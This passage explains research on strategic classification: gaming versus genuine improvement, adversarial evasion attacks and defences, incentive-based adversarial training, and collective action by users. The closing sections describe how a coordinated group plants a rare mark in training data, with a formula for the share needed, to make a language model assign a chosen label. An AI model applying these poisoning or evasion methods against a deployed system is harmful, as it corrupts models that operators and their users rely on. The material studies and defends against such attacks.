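Debt is a causal feature here because changing it changes the quality the lender wants to predict. A non-causal feature, or proxy, is only correlated with that quality, like the number of credit cards in Podimata's example.

A feature that affects repayment and one that is only correlated with it can look identical in past data. Suppose that 90 percent of borrowers with three credit cards repaid, compared with 80 percent of other borrowers, and that the figures were the same for borrowers with low debts compared with the rest. A model trained on these records will give both features equal weight. But perhaps people with three cards repaid more often only because earlier lenders had screened them. If applicants now open extra cards, more of the three-card group will be people who repay 80 percent of the time, and the feature will stop being useful. If they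 pay off debts instead, and debt caused defaults, their repayment rate will rise towards 90 percent.

Common sense isn't a reliable guide to which features are causal. An extra credit card might help someone through a month without income, or tempt them to borrow too much. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, mention employers who reward punctuality. The evidence suggests that this doesn't raise productivity, even though it sounds as if it would.

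They define the improvement that a rule f brings about as the average change in the true quality Y once everyone has responded:

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

Under this definition, a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if many people game it.

### Coaching and retaken tests

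Exam coaching can produce both genuine improvement and gaming, which an average does not separate. Suppose a course raises a student's score by 40 points, 25 from knowing more mathematics and 15 from guessing better on multiple-choice questions. This is improvement by the definition above, since the student is now better at mathematics. But a university that attributes all 40 points to mathematical knowledge will overrate students who could afford the course. Whether better guessing counts as gaming also depends on what the university is trying to predict. If its own exams are multiple choice, guessing well helps students pass them, so the skill is causal for exam results.

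Retaking a test can raise a score without any learning. Suppose luck moves each result up or down with a standard deviation of 30 points, and a university counts the better of two attempts. The second attempt adds about 17 points on average, even for a student who didn't study between them. If the university averages the attempts instead, luck adds nothing on average, and the result is more precise than a single score. A student who revises between attempts still benefits, which is presumably what the university wants.

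A test score isn't itself a cause of what a university cares about, because correcting a marking error changes the score and leaves the student the same. Yet tests do make people study. Miller and colleagues explain this with a small model, which we can read as being about a student. Study X raises ability Y, ability raises the test score Z, and the rule rewards only Z. If a student adds a to X and b to Z, the cost is

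½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²)

where the numbers C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how hard the changes are, separately and together, and are scaled so that C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. The best response is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. If studying makes the score easier to raise, C₁₂ is negative. At −0.5, for instance, the student studies more and ability rises by 0.5. At zero, the student raises only the score. At +0.5, studying gets in the way of raising the score, and ability falls by 0.5. The same rule can therefore encourage improvement, do nothing or cause harm, depending on what people find easy. An operator can't tell which by checking whether the features in its rule are causal.

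### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller and colleagues argue that anyone who can reliably design rules that reward improvement must already have solved a problem of cause and effect.

1. Changing a feature can raise a quality only if the feature is one of its causes, directly or through other things.
2. Whenever one thing causes another, some change to the cause raises the effect on average.
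3. Suppose someone has a general method that takes any data and any costs, and either returns a rule that makes people improve or reports that no such rule exists.
4. Take two things with a direct link between them, such as savings and steady work, without knowing which causes which. Ask the method for a rule that improves steady work, and tell it that people can change their savings for free but can't afford to change anything else. If savings lead to steady work, a suitable rule exists and the method returns one. If steady work leads to savings, changing the savings does nothing for work, and the method has to report failure.
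5. The answer therefore gives away the direction of the cause, and repeating the question for every link gives away all the directions. Data from mere observation generally can't settle these directions, so the method must get causal knowledge from somewhere else.

Sometimes no change to a cause will raise its effect on average. For example, a person who places larger bets at fair odds changes how much their wealth varies but not its average. Miller and colleagues prove that some change to a cause always raises its effect on average in a large family of models, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

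The assumption of a general method matters more in practice. A lender that needs one good rule for one product doesn't have to know every cause in its data, and it may rightly believe that paying off debt makes default less likely. But that belief is causal knowledge, and the lender didn't get it by fitting a model to old loan files. Miller and colleagues say they haven't shown the task to be impossible or even especially hard, only that attempts without causal reasoning are unlikely to succeed.

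The argument also applies to earlier research on gaming. Milli and colleagues and Braverman and Garg both assumed that a change costs people something only if it makes them better qualified. To specify such costs, an operator has to know which changes improve people's qualifications. Miller and colleagues show that the operator could work out the direction of every causal link from these costs, too.

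### Letting chance decide who faces the rule

An experiment can supply the missing knowledge. Miller and colleagues point out that I(f) is a treatment effect, with the rule in the place of the drug in a clinical trial. A lender could tell 1,000 randomly chosen customers that lower card balances will count in their favour, and tell another 1,000 nothing. If 85 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second later repay, the rule has raised repayment by about 5 percentage points. If balances fall but repayment doesn't change, the customers may have moved their debts to accounts the lender can't see.

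Such an experiment is expensive. The lender has to offer both groups the same loans on the same terms, because a cheaper loan is easier to repay. It also has to lend to people it would normally refuse, and wait until the loans are repaid or default before it knows the result.

### Which effort a rule can bring out

Even an operator that knows which actions cause improvement may be unable to make people choose them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider people who divide their effort among several actions, while the evaluator sees only the features that result. Suppose an hour of study raises a student's exam mark by 2 points and the coursework mark by 1, while an hour of copying raises the coursework mark by 3 but not the exam mark. If the exam has weight w in the final grade and coursework has weight 1 − w, an hour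 of study adds 1 + w to the grade and an hour of copying adds 3(1 − w). Studying therefore raises the grade more than copying does if the exam counts for more than half.

Suppose students can also memorise answers from past papers, which raises the exam mark by 3 points an hour and the coursework mark by 1. Memorising then beats studying whatever the weights are. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, in general, no decision rule can bring out the intended effort if people can get better features by moving that effort to another action. The school would have to change what it measures, for example by setting new kinds of questions every year.

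Their model assumes that people always try to raise their score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) turns to pass-or-fail decisions, where people put in only enough effort to have a reasonably high chance of passing. They may also misunderstand the rule or how the features affect one another. A borrower who doesn't realise that high debts lead to missed payments may open another card, even if paying off debt would have been the easier way to qualify. In such cases an operator may get more improvement by explaining how the features are connected than by changing their weights.

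### A field test in Kenya

Scoring systems that anticipate people's responses have mostly been theoretical. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports what the researchers believe is the first field test of one, the Kenyan experiment with the app that predicted people's incomes. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, and the app recorded more than 1,000 aspects of their phone use. Kenyan lending apps collect similar data to decide on loans. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the researchers offered cash payments based on predicted income or other predicted characteristics, such as intelligence test results.

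The team first measured how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks it paid participants a flat amount, and in others it gave them a randomly chosen reward for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to rewards as the number of people they called during working hours. Participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

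These differences between people do more damage than the average response does. If a rule pays β for each call and Δ extra calls cost a person ½cΔ², the best response is Δ = β/c. With β = 2 and c = 1, everyone makes two extra calls, and the operator can subtract two. But if c is 0.5 for half the people, they make four extra calls, and the operator can't distinguish them from people who naturally call more. The team's "strategy-robust" rule therefore tends to give less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. However, if the people who game most easily are the ones the operator is looking for, their gaming is informative, and the rule may give those behaviours more weight.

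In the last part of the study, researchers randomised whether participants faced a standard rule or a strategy-robust one, and whether they saw the formula. Each rule used at most three behaviours. The table shows the typical gap, in dollars, between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics predicted.

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
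|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 percent. Replacing it with the robust rule at the same time would limit the increase to 9.3 percent. The gap between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021), though for income alone it was too small to be sure of. The phone data predicted income and intelligence only weakly, so the results might differ for a lender with better data.

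Björkegren and colleagues' model predicted that the standard rule's error after disclosure would be $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. The model's forecast for the robust rule, $4.02, was close to the actual figure. This fits other evidence that people game less effectively than theory assumes, and it means that anticipating gaming helped much less than the model predicted.

The experiment measured how easily people change a behaviour, but not whether the change affects the trait that the behaviour is used to predict. This hardly matters for phone calls, since making more of them presumably doesn't make anyone richer. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), states that the model leaves out behaviours that affect the outcome, such as studying for a test. A lender using the method might give automatic payments less weight if some customers readily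 set them up in response to a reward, even though automatic payments prevent missed instalments. To avoid this, the lender would have to record whether each randomly assigned reward also changed repayment.

### Ranking insurers by how much they game

Some operators need to know who is gaming as well as which features are easy to game. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers more for members with more serious diagnoses on record. Recording a diagnosis can therefore increase an insurer's payment without changing anyone's health. An insurer that reports many diagnoses may be exaggerating, or its members may be sicker.

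Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, treat this as a causal question. They analyze the insurer as if it were a medical treatment, asking how the same person's recorded diagnoses would differ under another insurer. Suppose one insurer records a certain complication for 30 percent of its members and a second for 20 percent, but among members of the same age and medical history the figures are 25 and 20 percent. Half of the 10-point gap then comes from differences in membership. The remaining 5 points suggest that the first insurer exaggerates more. They don't show how much either insurer exaggerates, because the second may be doing it too. Chang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, data of this kind can be used to rank the parties by their tendency to game, but not to determine how much any of them games.

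The method was tested on synthetic data, where the true amount of gaming is known, and then on US data about diagnosis coding, where it identified features associated with gaming. Such a ranking seems better suited to choosing whom to audit than to deciding whom to punish, because an insurer that screens its members more thoroughly will also record more diagnoses, in members who really are ill.

### Choosing a cut-off when people can improve

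The operator's task can be easier when people are able to improve. Suppose the lender has estimated the qualifying score from a limited number of past loans and isn't sure that it is exactly 600. If people can't improve, only one cut-off avoids all mistakes, which is 600 if nobody games or 700 if people can fake up to 100 points. But if they can really improve by up to 100 points, any cut-off from 600 to 700 works. At 650, for instance, people with 550 to 649 points improve until they reach the cut-off, so everyone the lender approves is qualified. Everyone who started with 600 or more is approved too, provided those below 650 make the effort to improve.

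The lender should still choose a cut-off near the bottom of this range, because it then gains more new good borrowers and burdens qualified people less.

Real applicants can usually both fake a higher score and improve their true one. Say they can fake up to 50 points and earn up to another 50, and they fake first because it is easier. With a cut-off of 600, the lender approves people whose true scores are as low as 550. With a cut-off of 650, an applicant with 570 points fakes 50 and has to earn the other 30, which brings the true score to 600. The lender now makes no mistakes and still gains the people who started with 550 to 599 points. It should therefore raise the cut-off by the 50 points that people can fake, but not by the further 50 that they can earn.

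Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, develops the theory of learning in both situations, including how many examples an operator needs when people can improve and game. Naggita also looks for targets within people's reach. If a lender's only cut-off is out of reach for an applicant with 450 points, offering a small loan at 500 might give that person a reason to start paying off debts.

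The lender may not be able to hold the cut-off at the right level. In Couto and colleagues' lending model, a cycle can start when strict lenders tell refused applicants how to qualify. Lenders relax their standards, more users fake, lenders become strict again, and then more users improve.

If a lender reacts to such a wave of faking by blocking every change applicants make in response to its rule, it also turns away people who would have become good customers. Defence against sabotage has no equivalent error, because the operator loses nothing useful by removing a saboteur's false records, though a filter for poisoned data may also remove honest records by mistake.

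## Worst-case attackers and self-interested manipulators compared

An adversary who can't reach the training data can still alter the inputs of the finished model, which is called evasion. The evasion attacks mentioned so far were crude, such as wearing a mask to fool a face check, but researchers have mostly studied changes too small for a person to notice. They have designed defences against an opponent who wants the model to fail in any way possible, whereas people who game a credit score want only a loan.

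### Many small changes in the same direction

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 brightness values. Suppose a simple model scales these values to between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and classifies the photograph by whether the sum is above a cut-off. Raising or lowering each value by 0.03 at random typically moves the sum by about 0.02, because the effects mostly cancel out. An adversary who knows the weights can move the sum by 0.92 by raising every value with a positive weight and lowering all the others by the same 0.03.

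The gradient of a neural network's loss shows how the loss responds to small changes in each of the image's brightness values. The usual attack repeatedly computes this gradient and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the total change within the permitted limit.

Adversarial training runs such an attack throughout training. The computer alters each batch of images as harmfully as it can, then adjusts the model's parameters so that it classifies the altered images correctly. This is a minimax problem:

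minimise over f: E[max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)]

Here δ is the change to the input and Δ is the set of permitted changes.

In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) write that adversarial training has arguably been the most successful defence in practice, and that stronger or specially adapted attacks broke many others. Developers also use adversarial training on language models. *IH-Challenge* (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the right instruction when several conflict, while a program kept generating new attacks. The model also became more robust to kinds of attack absent from its training.

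A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a better one. Certified robustness rules this out for a particular input by proving that no permitted change can alter the prediction. In the simple model above, changes of up to 0.03 can move the sum by at most 0.92, so an image whose sum is 1 above the cut-off stays above it.

Large networks need other methods, such as randomised smoothing. The operator adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common label. A small alteration to the image hardly changes the collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of all possible noisy copies gets the most common label, no alteration with a total (Euclidean) size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ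 = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is about 0.58. Spread evenly over 3,072 brightness values, that is about 0.01 each, a third of the change in the earlier example. More noise can extend the guarantee but makes the images harder to recognise. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, provable defences have been difficult to scale to powerful networks and large image collections.

### One lender, two kinds of opponent

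The adversary in the minimax problem gains from every mistake, including the refusal of a qualified applicant. A rival lender or someone with a grudge might want that refusal, but no applicant tries to get themselves refused.

This difference can change which rule is best. Suppose applicants are again qualified if their true score is at least 600, with one unqualified applicant at each score below 600 and two qualified applicants at each score from 600 up. An adversary could move anyone's score by up to 100 points in either direction. Applicants can also move their own scores by up to 100 points, but they only want to be approved.

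| Cut-off | Mistakes if an adversary moves the scores | Mistakes if applicants move their own |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 200 |
| 600 | 300 | 100 |
| 700 | 400 | 0 |

A lender that prepares for the adversary will choose a cut-off of 500, which has the smallest number in the first column of mistakes. If the lender meets only applicants, 500 is the worst of the three cut-offs, because everyone with 400 to 599 points gets a loan despite being unqualified. The lower standard protects qualified applicants only from an attack that nobody in this case has a reason to make.

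*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that, in the standard model of gaming, manipulation lowers the operator's accuracy only when the person is unqualified. A qualified person who changes their file to get approved still receives the right decision.

Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, describe both opponents with one model, in which each person has a number r for how much more they value approval than refusal. If r is 1 for everyone, the model describes strategic classification. If r is 1 for unqualified people and −1 for qualified people, everyone wants the wrong answer, and the model describes evasion. Real preferences can be more mixed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people who could work from home or had paid leave often wanted to qualify for a test, while some people on low incomes without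 leave wanted to avoid one for fear of losing pay.

### A table of what the opponent wants

Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, extend this idea to predictors with many labels. They describe an opponent by a utility u(y, ŷ) for each true label y and predicted label ŷ. Someone who wants to disrupt traffic, for example, may gain more if a classifier labels a "stop" sign as "yield" than if it confuses two turn signs. In most of their experiments, the utility is 1 if the opponent wants y to be classified as ŷ and 0 if not. Given a model f, the opponent picks the permitted change to the input, δᵤ, that brings the most utility.

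An operator seldom knows these utilities exactly, so it draws up a set U of plausible ones and trains against the most damaging:

minimise over f: max over u in U of E[ℓ(f(x + δᵤ), y)]

Training against a set U of possible opponent utilities is ordinary training if U contains only the utility of an opponent who wants nothing and leaves the inputs alone, and adversarial training if U contains every possible utility. The full set includes a utility that assigns 1 to every wrong label, and an opponent with this utility succeeds whenever any wrong label is within reach. No other opponent can cause more mistakes, so the operator always prepares for this one.

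The same reasoning makes some smaller sets of opponents easy to handle. To defend against everyone who wants animals classified as vehicles or vehicles classified as animals, the operator can train against a single opponent who wants all of these changes. The lowest achievable error under incentive-based training then lies between the lowest error with no opponent and the lowest error against a worst-case adversary.

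### What the image tests found

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs described earlier. Its ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. Opponents could change each brightness value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the percentage of test images that ResNet18, a widely used image network, classified correctly.

| Training | Unaltered images | Opponent wants a change of broad category | Opponent wants a change within a category | Opponent wants any wrong label |
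|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 49.6 | 45.5 |
| Incentive-based, for changes of broad category | 85.1 | 73.4 | — | 33.4 |
| Incentive-based, for changes within a category | 78.9 | — | 52.5 | 40.7 |

Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 13.3 percentage points. When opponents wanted to turn animals into vehicles or the reverse, incentive-based training recovered 5.3 of these points and also withstood the attacks better (73.4 versus 67.4 percent). Much of adversarial training goes toward separating similar things, such as dogs and cats, because these are the easiest mistakes to provoke, but an opponent who wants a dog classified as a truck gains nothing from such mistakes.

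The gain was smaller when the opponent wanted changes within a category, and accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower than under adversarial training. These opponents behave much like a true adversary, so knowing their aims rules out little. The gain was larger when the opponent wanted a single wrong label for each class and the operator knew which. Accuracy then averaged 90.6 percent on unaltered images and 76.6 percent on attacked ones, compared with 79.8 and 68.6 percent under adversarial training.

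The tests closest to lending used opponents who ranked the classes by preference, like sellers on a second-hand platform who want their items to look in better condition in photographs. Such an opponent never attacks an item that is already in the top class, and may even correct the classifier when it has ranked an item too low. With random rankings of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, incentive-based training classified 61.0 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with 58.5 percent for adversarial training. This is a fairly small gain against the kind of opponent who motivated the research on gaming. A lender's gain could be larger or smaller, since results on these images are weak evidence about loan files.

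Incentive-based training barely improved on adversarial training when the set of plausible incentives included almost every possible label change. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups, so about 95 percent of label changes cross from one group to another. Against opponents who wanted such changes, ResNet18 scored 26.2 percent with incentive-based training and 25.6 percent with adversarial training.

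Defences also lower accuracy on images that nobody alters, so they improve overall accuracy only when attacks are common enough. On CIFAR-10, if attackers always want to change the predicted broad category, adversarial training gives more correct answers overall than ordinary training only when attackers alter more than about 16 percent of the images. For incentive-based training, the threshold is about 10 percent. An operator may still want a defence when attacks are rarer, because a deliberately caused mistake often does more damage than an accidental one.

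### Guessing the aims wrongly

The model trained against changes of broad category got only 33.4 percent right when the opponent wanted any wrong label, 12.1 points less than the adversarially trained model. When the opponent did want to change the broad category, it did 6 points better than the adversarially trained model. For attacked images, training on that assumption therefore improves expected accuracy only if the operator thinks the chance of facing a true adversary is less than about one in three.

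An opponent who knows which attacks the operator has neglected can do more harm. Ehrenberg and colleagues tested this by training VGG, another network design, to resist changes of broad category and then attacking it only with changes within a category. It got 23.8 percent right, compared with 46.4 percent for an adversarially trained VGG and 0.1 percent for an ordinary one. Defending against some changes evidently partly protects against others, but an attacker still gains a lot by learning what the operator has assumed.

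They also tested a compromise in which the model trains against the expected opponent some of the time and against randomly chosen others the rest of the time. For opponents with a single target per class, this mixture did better than adversarial training when the guess about the opponent was right, even if 80 percent of the training was against other opponents. When the guess was wrong in the most damaging way, every mixture did worse than adversarial training.

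Past attacks can help the operator guess which label an attacker wants. When attackers had attacked an ordinary model, the label they obtained always revealed the label they wanted. Many attacks on an adversarially trained model failed, and the resulting label revealed a single-target attacker's aim only 54 percent of the time. Comparing the exact alterations with simulated ones identified every target, but the operator needs both the original and altered images to do this, and an attacker is unlikely to supply both.

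Research on gaming has a similar problem with costs. Podimata describes a proof that an operator who trains for one assumed cost of manipulation gets no useful general guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right. This is a reason to prepare for a range of costs, which Levanon and Rosenfeld's method allows. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, add that an operator's decisions can change the later cost of manipulation. For instance, a strict rule might create a market for services that help people fake their files. They find that an operator who accounts for this effect faces less uncertainty and curbs gaming better over time.

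Adversarial training also involves guesses. Ehrenberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is safer than their method because it covers every aim, but it protects only against the kind and size of change used in training. A model trained against slight changes to every pixel may fail when someone crops the image. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) calls the focus on one type of change a major drawback of the standard theory, because an operator can't realistically know which type to expect.

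### How many examples each problem needs

Learning theorists compare the two problems by how many examples an operator needs to get close to the best achievable error. That error may be high, as it was for the adversary in the lending example. Without an opponent, the number is roughly d/ε if a perfect rule exists, where d is the VC dimension from the discussion of poisoning and ε is the error the operator will tolerate. With d = 10 and ε = 1 percent, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. If no perfect rule exists, getting within one percentage point of the best one takes about d/ε², or 100,000 examples.

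Defending against evasion seemed to require far more examples. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) gives a family of rules with VC dimension d = 1 for which any learner that must choose a rule from the family fails, however many examples it has. Adversarial training normally chooses its rule this way. Other methods could succeed, but the best known guarantee could require a number of examples exponential in d.

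Two papers closed this gap in 2026. In August, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) proved that the number of examples need only grow in proportion to d. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that learning to resist evasion requires at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning, whether or not a perfect rule exists. Both methods adversarially train many models, each on a random part of the data, and combine their predictions by majority vote. Suppose 101 models are each fooled by a different altered version of the same file. An adversary can fool any one model by finding the right version, but to win the vote it needs a single version that fools at least 51.

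Montasser also proves that for some families of rules this can take as many as 2^(d+1) − 1 models, which is 2,047 for d = 10, and that extra examples don't reduce the number. Ordinary learning needs only three models, and for linear rules the number needed for robustness grows only in proportion to d. The theory doesn't show that adversarial training of today's networks works well with little data. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that robustness can still require more examples for particular data distributions, and that long adversarial training can improve results on the training images while making them worse on new ones.

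Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that if each person gaming a predictor can choose among at most k other files, the number of examples needed for training rises by a factor of about log k. Going from 10 possible changes to 1,000 therefore triples this factor.

When there are unlimited possible rules, gaming can make an easy learning problem impossible. Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, construct an example with d = 1 in which people move a limited distance along a line. A small version has three people, at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓, who can each move by up to ⅓. One rule accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101, which the first and third person can reach but the second can't. Each of the eight possible groups of people has a similar rule that lets in exactly that group, and the rules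 use different decimals so that no two accept the same point. Versions with more people work in the same way, and no number of examples is enough to learn a family of rules that includes all these versions.

Self-interested people can cause more trouble here than an adversary because the learner can infer less from an example. In the evasion problem, when a perfect rule exists, the learner can infer from a qualified applicant's file that the rule must accept every altered version of it. In the gaming problem, the learner can infer only that the applicant can reach some acceptable file, and as Cohen and colleagues point out, it doesn't know which.

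Lenders don't use rules as contrived as one that accepts only 1.101 and 3.101. Filmus and colleagues prove that a learnable problem stays learnable under gaming if both the rules and the possible changes can be described with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. Most common models meet this condition. For linear rules, Sundaram and colleagues show that gaming doesn't raise the standard measure of how hard a problem is to learn, whatever outcomes people want, provided the same change costs everyone the same. If costs vary freely from person to person, the measure becomes infinite with as few as two features.

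Learning is harder when people differ in the changes they can make and the operator doesn't know how they differ. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023) shows that the number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules. In ordinary learning it grows with the logarithm of that number, so 1,024 candidates require only about twice as many examples as 32.

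When an operator learns from one applicant at a time, it can normally follow the majority of its candidate rules, and each mistake eliminates at least half of them. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) shows that this method can fail in every round when applicants game the rules. For example, a lender might have ten candidate rules, each accepting a different certificate, and applicants might be able to get any one of the ten. Only one rule accepts each certificate, so the majority accepts none, and the lender refuses a qualified applicant who has no certificate. Under any one of the candidate rules, this applicant would have got the right certificate and been approved. The lender therefore can't eliminate any rule, and it makes the same mistake with the next applicant. It does better by accepting any certificate that even a small share of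 its candidate rules accept, because it can then eliminate a rule each time it approves an unqualified applicant.

### Which opponent to prepare for

Worst-case training is prudent when the operator doesn't know what its opponents want, when a single failure would do serious harm, or when opponents can probe the model for neglected weaknesses. A malware detector may face extortionists, spies and vandals, and a list of their aims would soon be out of date. If the operator can precisely describe the changes an attacker could make and can accept the loss of accuracy, certified robustness is better still.

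Worst-case training can also be useful against changes that nobody has a motive to make. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains a language model together with an attacker, a second model that rewrites both harmful and harmless requests to get the wrong response. No user wants a harmless request refused, but users sometimes word one in a way that looks suspicious, and this training prepares the model for that. Clerical errors can also lower a qualified borrower's score. But such accidents are usually far less damaging than the worst possible change, so a lender that trains for the worst case would still be overcautious.

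The self-interested model suits cases in which people submit their own files and clearly prefer one outcome, as with loans, school places or the grading of goods for sale. In these cases, the operator should be more confident about what people want than about how much money or effort each change takes, and should prepare for a range of possible amounts. If a lender worries that a third party might lower an applicant's score, it can notify applicants of changes to their files. Applicants have a strong incentive to report a false entry, and notifying them does much less harm than lowering the cut-off from 700 to 500.

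## Users who change what a model learns

Faking a credit score or disguising a photograph changes one case but not the predictor. Users can also change the predictor itself, because many operators train their next model on what people did with the last one. A streaming service learns about a listener from the songs they skip, and it can also learn about a song if enough listeners skip it.

### Listening with future recommendations in mind

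Recommendation systems learn from clicks, skips and likes, and their designers usually assume that these reactions depend only on the song or video. But users who expect the system to learn from their reactions may react differently. For example, someone might want to watch a cat video but not click on it, for fear that the system will then recommend only cat videos.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people do this. They recruited 750 people to use a music player they had built, and analysed 657 of them after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions. The player chose the songs at random, so differences between groups had to come from what the participants believed. Half of them expected personal recommendations at the end, while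 the other half thought the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information about the algorithm.

Participants told about likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told about listening time. That difference might only reflect people following a researcher's hints, but participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently on almost every measure from those who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

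A service that changes its algorithm therefore can't assume that people will keep reacting as they did in the old data. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is on a real service, since it was short and nobody depended on the player. These listeners differ from loan applicants who fake a score, because they usually want the predictor to be accurate about them.

### Choosing which data to report

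Sometimes the user and the operator want different models. In *Learning with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues (2026) study a user who can report any data without penalty to an operator that can't check them. In the simplest case, the model has one setting between 0 and 1. The user's true data would lead the operator to choose w, but the user would prefer w + b. The operator knows b and, before seeing the report, considers every w equally likely.

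Suppose b is 0.1. A user reporting an exact number would be tempted to add 0.1, the operator would subtract it, and the user would add more. A vaguer report can still be credible. If the user says only whether w is below or above 0.3, the operator will choose the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user with w = 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so nobody gains by lying. As b grows, the dividing line moves down, and at b = ¼ it reaches zero. Every user would then say "above", and the operator would ignore the report. Aryal and colleagues prove that the user can influence the model in this case only if b is less than ¼. With several settings, a user may still report honestly on those where the two sides agree.

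This differs from data poisoning, in which the operator trains on false data as if they were true. In the theory, the user also reports a whole dataset, but on a platform with millions of users, one person's data hardly affect the shared model, however cleverly that person chooses them.

### A collective plants a signal

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked how many people it takes. A share α of users agree on how to alter their own data, and everyone else carries on as before. The operator trains on the mixture

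P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

where P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data and P* that of the altered data. This is the contamination model of data poisoning with different letters.

In the main strategy, called planting a signal, members of a collective add a mark that ordinary data rarely contain and attach the label they want. For example, freelancers might put an unusual symbol in their résumés and list a sought-after skill. If this works, the model later assigns that skill to any résumé with the symbol. The collective's success, S(α), is the probability that a randomly chosen person would get the desired label by adding the mark.

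Success depends mainly on ξ, the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark. Suppose the operator has the best possible classifier, which gives each file the most common label among files exactly like it. The collective can then fail only where ordinary files are at least as common as its own. If it fails on a share q of its marked files, these make up αq of all the data, and the ordinary files that outvote them make up at most (1 − α)ξ. So q can't be larger than ((1 − α)/α)ξ, which gives

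S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α)ξ

The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a chosen level of success. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) traces the term to the sociologists Marwell and Oliver. A share of ξ/(1 − S + ξ) is enough for success S, according to the formula. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 has the symbol, a collective that wants 90 percent success needs about 0.1 percent of the data, or 25 résumés out of 25,000. If one in 100 has it, the collective needs about 9 percent, or nearly 2,300 résumés.

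A collective is less likely to succeed against a less accurate classifier, which may miss a rare pattern. Hardt and colleagues corrected their formulas for such classifiers in 2024. Members who can't change their labels can add the mark only if they already have the right label, so the collective needs more people. A collective can also try to erase a signal. Video makers who don't want length to affect their ranking could give each video the label a typical video would get regardless of length. They would have to pool their data to find out what is typical.

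### Dashes in résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform, in more than 2,000 training runs. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of the résumés to predict which of ten IT skills a person had. Simulated members inserted a rarely used dash every 20 words. When these members could also change the label, they controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 altered résumés, less than 0.5 percent of the training data.

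Members who could change only the text needed about 10 percent of the résumés that already had the target skill to get the model to include that skill in its predictions, and even then the model didn't reliably rank it first. This was roughly 1 percent of all résumés for database administrators, 2 percent for web developers and 5 percent for software developers. The theory suggests that the ranking was unreliable because the dash has to compete with everything else in a résumé that points to another skill. The collective did much better when the researchers weakened this competing evidence by making some labels random. It also did better when the model trained for longer.

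Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that a participating freelancer's expected income rises by at least S(α)β, where β is the extra income that the desired label brings. If the label is worth $200 a month and 80 percent of marked résumés get it, participants gain at least $160 a month on average. The calculation treats β as fixed, but clients might stop paying extra for freelancers labeled "web developers" if many of them turned out not to be web developers.

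### Where to put a song

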